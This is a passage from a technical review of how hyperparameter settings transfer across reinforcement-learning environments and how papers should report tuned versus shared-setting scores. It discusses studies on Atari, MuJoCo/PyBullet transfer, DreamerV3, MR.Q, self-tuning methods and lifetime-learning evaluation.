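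Here m is the number of candidate values, and r is the rank of value h in context c. A low score means the ranking stays the same, so a user can probably keep the old value. If three learning rates rank first, second and third in one game and in the reverse order in another, their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good hyperparameter values mostly carried over between the two agents but mostly did not between the two lengths of training. Their scores, which are higher when good values carry over less, were all below 0.5 between agents and were highest between games.

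This comparison exaggerates the difference between games and agents, because the THC score uses the range of ranks, which can only grow as researchers add contexts. If five values were ranked at random, the score would average 0.4 for two agents and almost 1 for 26 games. A score just below 0.5 between two agents is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Noise can also lower the score, because if all the intervals overlap, every value gets the same rank and the score is 0, even though the experiment has not shown which value is best.

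The results for individual games are stronger evidence. After 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 (the number of stored steps in each update) was the best choice for DrQ(ε) in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, but the worst in nearly all the other games. For DER, a discount factor of 0.99 was best in 12 games and worst in Private Eye. DER's performance in Gopher improved about 28-fold when it computed returns over one step, instead of its usual 10, before relying on its own estimates.

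Some of the changes between short and long training were also unexpected. The optimiser adds a small constant, also called epsilon, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, and most researchers don't tune it. The best value was below 0.00015 in short training but 0.015 in long training. Networks with a quarter of the usual width in their image-processing layers were the worst choice in short training and the best in long training.

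Researchers often tune on three to five games and then report results on the whole suite. Obando-Ceron and colleagues doubt that this is rigorous and conclude that no single setting will perform well in every environment. They suggest that agents might adjust their hyperparameters during training instead.

### From one simulator to another

Engineers often train a robot controller in a simulator and then use it on a real robot, whose physics is never quite the same. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, imitated this step by transferring policies between two simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, which calculate contact and friction differently. They trained PPO, SAC, DDPG and A2C on four tasks that exist in both. For each algorithm, task and direction of transfer, they tried 100 random hyperparameter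 settings with three seeds each, for a total of 9,600 trained policies.

They measured the score in the training simulator minus the score in the other simulator. They fitted a model to predict this difference from the hyperparameters, and used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate each hyperparameter's contribution. High learning rates and low discount factors were generally associated with smaller differences, although the learning rate mattered less for SAC. The patterns were similar whichever simulator was used for training. The difference was most sensitive to the hyperparameters on HalfCheetah and hardly depended on them on the simpler Inverted Pendulum.

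Kong and colleagues moved the trained policy to the other simulator without retraining it, so they measured which settings produce policies that keep their scores there. They did not test whether a good setting stays good when learning starts again in a new environment. The same learning rate could work best in both simulators even if no policy kept its score after the move.

A small difference can also be a bad result, because a policy that fails equally in both simulators has a difference of zero. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 20 steps away counts for only about 1% of its value, so the agent may learn little that could be lost in a new simulator. The model's recommended setting for A2C had a discount factor of 0.82 and a learning rate of 0.007. The researchers checked it against the most similar settings they had run, and in six of eight cases the policies scored higher in the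 new simulator than in the old one. But they had already used these runs to fit the model, and they do not report whether the policies were any good. The score in the new simulator is a better basis for choosing a setting than how little the score changes.

### Separate games for tuning and evaluation

Castro wants researchers to compare algorithms only on games that they did not use for tuning. Most reinforcement-learning research aims to develop methods that work on new problems, rather than to play Atari well, and a score on games used to choose the setting is poor evidence that a method will do so. He also shows that the result of comparing DQN with Rainbow can change greatly depending on the subset of games, so researchers need to say which games they used for tuning and which for comparison.

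His argument about evaluation is convincing, but it doesn't settle how many games to tune on. The original Atari proposal used five. In the simple model, the setting that scores best on five games keeps 68% of its advantage in a new game if the correlation between games is 0.3, but only 36% if the correlation is 0.1. The results of Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the correlation is low for some hyperparameters. A poor score on the evaluation games could then mean either that the algorithm has no good shared setting or that the researchers tuned on too few games to find one.

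Leaving out one game or one group of games at a time would avoid most of this problem. Researchers would tune a setting on the remaining games and test it on those left out, repeating this until every game had been left out once. This would keep the separation that Castro wants while using nearly the whole suite for tuning.

Neither approach keeps games new forever, because researchers who have seen results on the evaluation games can adjust their next algorithm in response.

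### What could reconcile the results

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. The JumpStart researchers asked whether a transferred default beats the library's default, while Patterson and colleagues asked whether transferred settings rank algorithms correctly. A setting can beat the library's default and still rank algorithms incorrectly. The transferred defaults still fell 0.23 short of full tuning, and if that shortfall differed between algorithms, it could easily change the order of two with similar scores. The JumpStart results do not show whether the six algorithms kept their order with the transferred defaults.

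The interquartile mean also hides some failures because it drops the worst quarter of results, which is 35 of the 140 combinations of algorithm and environment in the JumpStart test. All 35 could be collapses like DQN's on Lunar Lander without changing the score of 0.70. The optimality gap includes these results, and its value of 0.41 is consistent with many such collapses.

The number of tuning environments may be the most important of the real differences between the studies. The JumpStart defaults drew on dozens of environments, while the simulated papers drew on two. In the simple model, at a correlation of 0.1, this difference alone could raise the share of the advantage that carries over from 18% to 85%. Patterson and colleagues saw an improvement with three and four tasks, which is consistent with this effect.

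The width of each environment's region of good values probably matters too. In the JumpStart data, the good values of a typical hyperparameter covered more than half of the search range, so the regions for different environments were likely to overlap. DQN's good step sizes in Cartpole and Puddle World barely overlapped. The median rule also makes better use of broad regions because it picks values near the middle, while a setting chosen by its average performance on two tasks may be at the edge of a region and fall outside it in the next task.

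The regions may have been broad partly because the agents learned offline. The recorded data stay the same whatever the setting, so a poor learning rate affects only what the agent learns from them. An online agent collects its own data, and if a bad setting stops it from finding any reward early on, it will have little to learn from later. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect that the constant change in an online agent's data explains much of the inconsistency they found.

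One setting can sometimes work across tasks in online learning too. In the online experiments of Kleuker and colleagues, SAC lost only 17.5% of its tuned score when it used one setting for seven continuous tasks, though they measured that loss on the same tasks they used for tuning. Some algorithms are also hard to set in offline learning, since in JumpStart the most influential hyperparameter often changed between continuous tasks.

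No study has varied these factors one at a time, but an experimenter could separate some of them using the stored runs from the six small tasks. The experimenter could tune on two, three, four or five tasks, test on the rest, and compare the usual champion with a setting built by the median rule. If the median rule did much better, the choice of method would explain part of the difference between the studies. If both methods still failed on Lunar Lander after tuning on the other five tasks, it would be more likely that DQN's good regions are too narrow or that Lunar Lander is too unlike the other tasks.

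## Whether algorithms should be judged on one setting

The case for judging an algorithm at one shared hyperparameter setting depends on what readers need from a published score:

1. Many users can't run a sweep in the environment where they want to use the algorithm.
2. A published score should predict how well the algorithm will work for its users.
3. A per-environment tuned score doesn't predict this for users who can't do the tuning behind it.
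4. Papers should therefore report the score of a shared setting.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is true of many industrial systems. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, list heating and ventilation, data-centre cooling and water treatment as examples. An operator can't restart a water treatment plant 48 times to compare step sizes.

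The premise fails for users who can repeat the sweep in an accurate simulator of their own environment. For them, a tuned score from fresh runs is a fair forecast. Small inaccuracies in the simulator could matter, though. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025) tests PPO on four simulated parking tasks that differ only in the angle of the parking space. A setting tuned on perpendicular parking also worked for two kinds of diagonal parking, but it failed at parallel parking, even after the reward function was adjusted. PPO needed different learning rates, larger buffers and batches, and longer training to succeed there.

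The second premise leaves out scores meant to explain rather than forecast. A researcher may want to know whether a new way of exploring helps when everything else is set well. A shared setting can obscure the answer. Patterson and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether one version of DDPG was better at WalkerRun or was only hurt less by the shared setting. Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, accepts the usual offline tuning as a reasonable way to assess how well algorithms can perform, but considers it a limited test of whether they are ready for practical use.

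The third premise is correct, but a shared-setting score can also overestimate performance in a new environment, so the argument supports judging algorithms on held-out environments rather than on one shared setting. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, ran a similar test on image classifiers that learn new classes over time, tuning each method on tasks built from one dataset and evaluating it on tasks built from another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance. The same tuning problem arises in reinforcement learning, though the study did not cover it.

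### One odd environment

A shared setting might seem to punish an algorithm unfairly for a single unusual environment. When experimenters choose the setting by its average score, the possible damage is limited. Suppose one setting is the best in every environment except one, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Using that setting everywhere loses at most 1 point in the odd environment, so

$$\text{tuning gap} \leq \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

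That is at most 0.17 with six environments and less than 0.02 with 57. The objection is much stronger when experimenters choose the setting by its score in the worst environment. Publishing the score in every environment helps in both cases, because readers can see whether the algorithm failed in one strange environment or did somewhat worse in all of them.

### Reporting the cost of tuning instead

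Researchers could also keep the tuned score and report how much tuning it took. Hakhverdyan points out that typical evaluations leave out the data needed for a hyperparameter search. If evaluations included it, users could judge whether tuning would be worthwhile in their own environment.

Suppose a user tries K settings in the real environment, one run each, and then keeps the best. The trial runs score s_trial on average, the best setting scores s_best, and the shared setting would have scored s_shared from the start. If T is the total time the system will operate, measured in run lengths, tuning pays off when

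$$T > K \, \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{trial}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{shared}}}$$

If the best setting scores 0.9, the average trial 0.3 and the shared setting 0.7, tuning with 48 trials is worthwhile only if the system operates for more than 144 run lengths, including the trials. A user with a shorter project would do better with the shared setting, even though the tuned one scores higher. In a simulator, the trials use only computing time, so tuning becomes worthwhile far sooner.

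A curve of performance against the number of settings tried would therefore be more useful than either the tuned score or the shared score alone. Experimenters who have run a grid search can calculate it by drawing random subsets of their stored results. The shared score is still useful to someone who can't run any trials and needs to know which setting to start with and how well it works.

### DreamerV3

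An algorithm with a good enough shared setting would make much of this dispute unnecessary. DreamerV3 is one of the best-known attempts at one. It learns a model of its environment (a world model) and trains its policy on sequences the model predicts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on over 150 tasks in eight benchmarks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

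The learning rate, batch size, discount factor and weights of the loss terms stay the same on every task. A few other choices vary by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Action repeat | Parallel copies of the environment | Replay ratio | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 1 | 1 | 64 | 32 | 200 million |
| DMLab (3D mazes and other 3D tasks) | 30 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 200 million |
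| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 200 million |
| Atari | 57 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 200 million |
| Atari100K (short training) | 26 | 4 | 1 | 128 | 200 million |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tasks) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 200 million |
| Control from joint positions and speeds | 18 | 2 | 16 | 512 | 12 million |
| Control from images | 20 | 2 | 16 | 512 | 12 million |

The replay ratio is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects. It varies by a factor of 32 across benchmarks, a wide range for an algorithm presented as having a "single configuration". Hafner and colleagues defend this as a choice about how much compute to use. In their tests on two environments, more training per step predictably improved performance, so a user could set the ratio as high as their compute allows without running a sweep. They say they set it to fit each benchmark's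 step budget. But the step budget alone doesn't determine the ratio, since Atari100K has fewer steps than either control benchmark and also a lower ratio.

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with specialised algorithms that other researchers had tuned for each benchmark. DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero, a strong planning algorithm, on Atari, and matched the best specialised algorithm on ProcGen. On DMLab, it scored higher after 100 million steps than two earlier algorithms did after a billion. On Atari100K, EfficientZero still had the best published score. DreamerV3 also beat PPO on every benchmark. Hafner and colleagues used one setting for PPO throughout, following published recommendations and tuning the learning rate, entropy bonus and amount of data per update.

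These comparisons show that one setting can beat specialised algorithms on the benchmarks where those algorithms were tuned. For many users, that is more useful to know than DreamerV3's tuning gap, which the comparisons don't measure because nobody tuned DreamerV3 separately for each environment.

### How one setting can suit very different rewards

DreamerV3 uses the same entropy bonus in every environment, so its policy update rescales returns to keep the two in balance. The weight on an action becomes

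$$\frac{R^{\lambda} - v}{\max(1, S)}$$

where R is the estimated return, v is the critic's prediction, and S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. Suppose most returns fall within a range of 1,000 points in one game and 5 points in another. An action that earns 100 points more than expected in the first game gets a weight of 0.1, and so does one that earns 0.5 more in the second. The same entropy bonus can then work in both.

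The lower limit of 1 prevents the agent from magnifying noise when it has found almost no reward. If returns range over only 0.01, dividing by that range would make random errors 100 times larger. But when a task's rewards are all tiny, the limit also gives them less weight relative to the entropy bonus, even if they are frequent and informative, so a user may still need to rescale them.

Large rewards also cause problems for the critic, because squared errors grow with the size of the target. DreamerV3's critic predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values, called bins, that are spaced further apart as they get larger. If neighbouring bins lie at 10 and 20, the training target for a return of 14 is 60% on the first and 40% on the second, which averages to 14. If they lie at 10,000 and 20,000, a return of 14,000 gets the same percentages. The size of the update depends on the error in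 these probabilities, not on the size of the return. Unlike DQN's reward clipping, this method preserves the difference between large and small rewards.

Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different weight in the world model's loss for detailed 3D scenes than for simple games. DreamerV3 ignores two of the loss terms once they are small enough, which made it workable to use a single weight for both.

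When Hafner and colleagues removed these devices one at a time on 14 tasks, each mattered on some tasks but had little effect on others. The devices also don't always help other algorithms. In Adkins and colleagues' experiments, percentile scaling of advantages made PPO perform worse at its best shared setting.

### MR.Q and the same fixed setting on more tasks

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, a smaller and faster algorithm for the same goal. MR.Q learns to predict rewards and what follows each action, but uses these predictions only to build an internal description of the situation. Separate networks then learn values and a policy from that description, whether the input was an image or a list of joint positions. MR.Q also divides its value targets by the average absolute reward, so multiplying every reward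 by 100 leaves the targets unchanged.

Fujimoto and colleagues used the same learning rates, batch size, discount factor and loss weights in 118 environments. The input network differs between images and joint data, and the policy's output function differs between discrete and continuous actions. Both choices follow from the type of environment, so a user can make them without testing alternatives. Action repeat, image processing and training length also vary by benchmark.

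The researchers compared MR.Q with DreamerV3, PPO, specialised algorithms and TD-MPC2, which also uses a world model and fixed hyperparameters:

| Benchmark | Environments | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym walking tasks | 5 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| Control from joint data | 28 | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | 566 (TD7) |
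| Control from images | 28 | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 10 million frames | 57 | 2.54 | 3.74 | not tested | −0.09 | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older algorithm, and Atari scores are relative to human players. Scores on the two control benchmarks have a maximum of 1,000 per task. TD7 is a particularly clear example of the danger of tuning to one benchmark. With the settings recommended for Gym, it ranked first on Gym but far behind MR.Q and TD-MPC2 on the control tasks, which use the same physics simulator as Gym.

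PPO's scores warrant more caution. Fujimoto and colleagues ran it at a software library's default settings, and on Atari it did worse than random play on average. MR.Q's setting came from a design process that took these benchmarks into account. A comparison at fixed settings is fair only if each algorithm has had a similar opportunity for tuning.

### How far developers fitted the settings to the benchmarks

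Hafner and colleagues say they rejected some alternatives because they worked less well on average across domains or lacked stable hyperparameters. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise looked for design choices that perform well across benchmarks. Both groups therefore chose their designs at least partly by how well they worked on the kinds of task they reported. This is a weaker form of fitting than tuning for each game, because a choice has to work across the whole collection, but the researchers still know the collection in advance.

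Minecraft is the closest thing to a held-out test in DreamerV3's evaluation. Training takes about nine days on one GPU, so Hafner and colleagues used the default hyperparameters without tuning them for Minecraft. Finding a diamond requires gathering and crafting a long sequence of items. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one within 100 million steps, while none of the IMPALA, Rainbow or PPO agents did, even though the researchers had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for the task. Still, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Minecraft is also just one environment, and Hafner and colleagues built this version of the task themselves.

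Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments provide another test, since their 28 control tasks include ten that were not in DreamerV3's own benchmark for joint data. We can average their published scores separately for the two groups:

| Algorithm | 18 tasks in DreamerV3's benchmark | Ten other tasks | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 869 | 776 | 835 |
| TD-MPC2 | 895 | 582 | 783 |
| TD7 | 717 | 295 | 566 |
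| DreamerV3 | 758 | 120 | 530 |

The ten tasks involve simulated dogs, humanoids, four-legged robots and a fish. DreamerV3 hardly learned any of the dog or humanoid tasks. Its score probably dropped partly because these tasks are harder, since TD7 also did much worse on this group. MR.Q shows that a fixed setting can handle most of them, but its developers had all 28 tasks available during design, so its 776 is not a held-out score. The two tasks with four-legged robots also appear in DreamerV3's image benchmark.

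MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 comes entirely from the ten additional tasks. Someone who thinks dogs and humanoids are odd cases would prefer TD-MPC2, even though both algorithms kept their settings fixed. Using one setting limits how much researchers can tune, but the choice of tasks still affects which algorithm wins.

Fujimoto and colleagues also changed MR.Q's design choices one at a time. Replacing the bin-based reward prediction with ordinary squared error raised the average Gym score by 0.10 but lowered the Atari score by 0.79. Predicting only one step ahead when training the internal description raised the Gym score by 0.07 but lowered the Atari score by 0.33. A developer who tested only on Gym might reasonably have made both changes. Removing the division by average reward had no clear effect on any of the four benchmarks, so it may matter less than its purpose suggests.

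### Algorithms that tune themselves

Researchers could instead let the algorithm adjust its hyperparameters during learning, as Nolle and colleagues suggest for agents that face unknown future tasks. Each environment would then get its own values without a sweep, so automatic tuning could keep much of the benefit of per-environment tuning.

The tuner has settings too, such as the list of candidate values and how often it switches between them. If researchers choose these separately for each environment, the original problem returns. In the extreme case, they could list only the best value for each environment, which would be ordinary per-environment tuning. In a fair comparison, researchers therefore treat the learning algorithm and its tuner as one algorithm and keep the tuner's settings fixed across environments. The learning rate can still vary between environments, as long as the tuner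 chooses it.

*ULTHO* (2025) tunes hyperparameters within a single run. It treats the choice of values as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks from several options and gradually favours those that have given higher rewards. ULTHO groups the options by hyperparameter and scores them by the returns that follow. The agent's learning curve includes any reward lost while trying bad values, so there is no hidden sweep to account for. To test whether ULTHO removes the need for tuning, experimenters should use the same groups, candidate values and amount of exploration in every environment.

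Some tuners train many separate agents and keep the best setting. If a tuner uses 50 runs of one million steps each before a final run of the same length, the result has taken 51 million steps. Comparing it with a fixed-setting algorithm after one million steps would leave out the 50 million steps used for tuning. An algorithm that uses all 51 million steps in a single run is a useful additional baseline, though some users care more about the final agent's performance than about the steps used to find it.

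ARLBench, introduced in 2024, is a benchmark for comparing hyperparameter tuning methods on DQN, PPO and SAC. Testing a tuner requires many training runs, so ARLBench limits the compute needed by using a small selection of environments meant to represent a larger set. However, developers who repeatedly adjust a tuner on this selection can fit its settings to those environments. They should freeze the tuner and test it on other environments before describing it as a general solution.

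### Agents that learn for a lifetime

Behdin (2026), in *Position*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems should continue to learn after deployment. A normal hyperparameter sweep is impossible for such an agent, even in principle, because it would require running every candidate setting for the agent's whole lifetime, which has not happened yet.

Mesbahi and colleagues proposed imitating this situation by tuning on only k percent of the agent's lifetime. If the experiment lasts n steps, they run each setting for

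$$\left\lfloor \frac{k\,n}{100} \right\rfloor$$

steps, choose the best one, and then run it for the full n steps without further changes. In most of their tests, k was 1. An experiment of 10 million steps therefore allowed 100,000 steps per tuning run.

DQN did badly under this rule. In one task, it moved a paddle to catch falling objects while two parts of its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. It learned quickly at first, but its performance collapsed after 100,000 steps. The same happened in a version of Cartpole that never ends and whose rules never change. A setting can therefore fail because the agent runs for longer than it did during tuning, even if the environment stays the same.

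Tuning on a small part of the lifetime favoured settings that learn fast. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. In Cartpole, the 1% tuning selected random exploration on 1% of steps instead of 10%. Choosing settings by their worst run tended to produce more cautious values, but it didn't prevent performance from collapsing. Performance improved as tuning covered more of the lifetime, and how much tuning DQN needed depended on the environment.

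SAC had a similar problem on a four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. With settings tuned on 1% of the lifetime, SAC learned to walk more quickly than it did with the defaults, but it learned almost nothing after the task changed.

Several methods designed to keep networks able to learn reduced these failures, although none was best everywhere. Keeping the network's weights close to their starting values helped DQN most in Jelly Bean World, a large grid of objects whose rewards change over time, but it made SAC worse on the robot. Layer normalisation worked well in Cartpole under all three rules for choosing a setting but failed in Jelly Bean World, where the researchers allowed tuning on 20% of the agent's lifetime.

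The tuning method also affects which algorithms look useful. In *Position*, a later version of the work, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) report that all algorithms succeeded equally when tuned over their whole lifetime. With limited tuning, the algorithms designed for continual learning did better than the standard ones, an advantage that lifetime tuning had hidden.

The k-percent rule limits how far into the agent's life the experimenters can see while tuning, but not the total amount of tuning. For DQN in the catching task, the listed values make a grid of 960 settings, each with ten tuning runs. If the researchers ran the full grid, tuning took 960 million steps, the equivalent of 96 complete lifetimes. An operator with one water treatment plant could not do this. Mesbahi and colleagues intended the rule for evaluating algorithms, not as a practical tuning method, and it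 works well for evaluation. To imitate deployment more closely, the rule would also have to require that all the trials fit within the first k percent of a single lifetime.

### What a paper should report

The right hyperparameter setting depends on which claim the paper makes:

| Purpose | How to choose the setting | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Use in new environments without tuning | One setting, chosen on other environments | Score in each held-out environment, and every choice that varied between benchmarks |
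| Best performance in one known environment | Tune in that environment or its simulator | Score from fresh runs, number of trials, and steps or computing time spent on them |
| Finding out whether a design change helps | Tune both versions with the same budget in each environment | Scores from fresh runs, shared-setting scores and tuning gaps |
| An algorithm that tunes itself | Fix the tuner's settings across environments | Score after counting all the experience the tuner used |
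| An agent that learns for a lifetime | Tune only on an early part of the lifetime | Performance over the whole lifetime, the share used for tuning, and the total experience spent on it |

One complete sweep can support several of these reports, and experimenters then need fresh runs only for the settings they select.

Many researchers lack the compute for a complete hyperparameter sweep of an algorithm as large as DreamerV3. They can still publish a useful shared-setting score if they name the environments that influenced the setting and keep a few others unused until the final evaluation. Without the sweep, they should not claim that the algorithm is insensitive to its hyperparameters.
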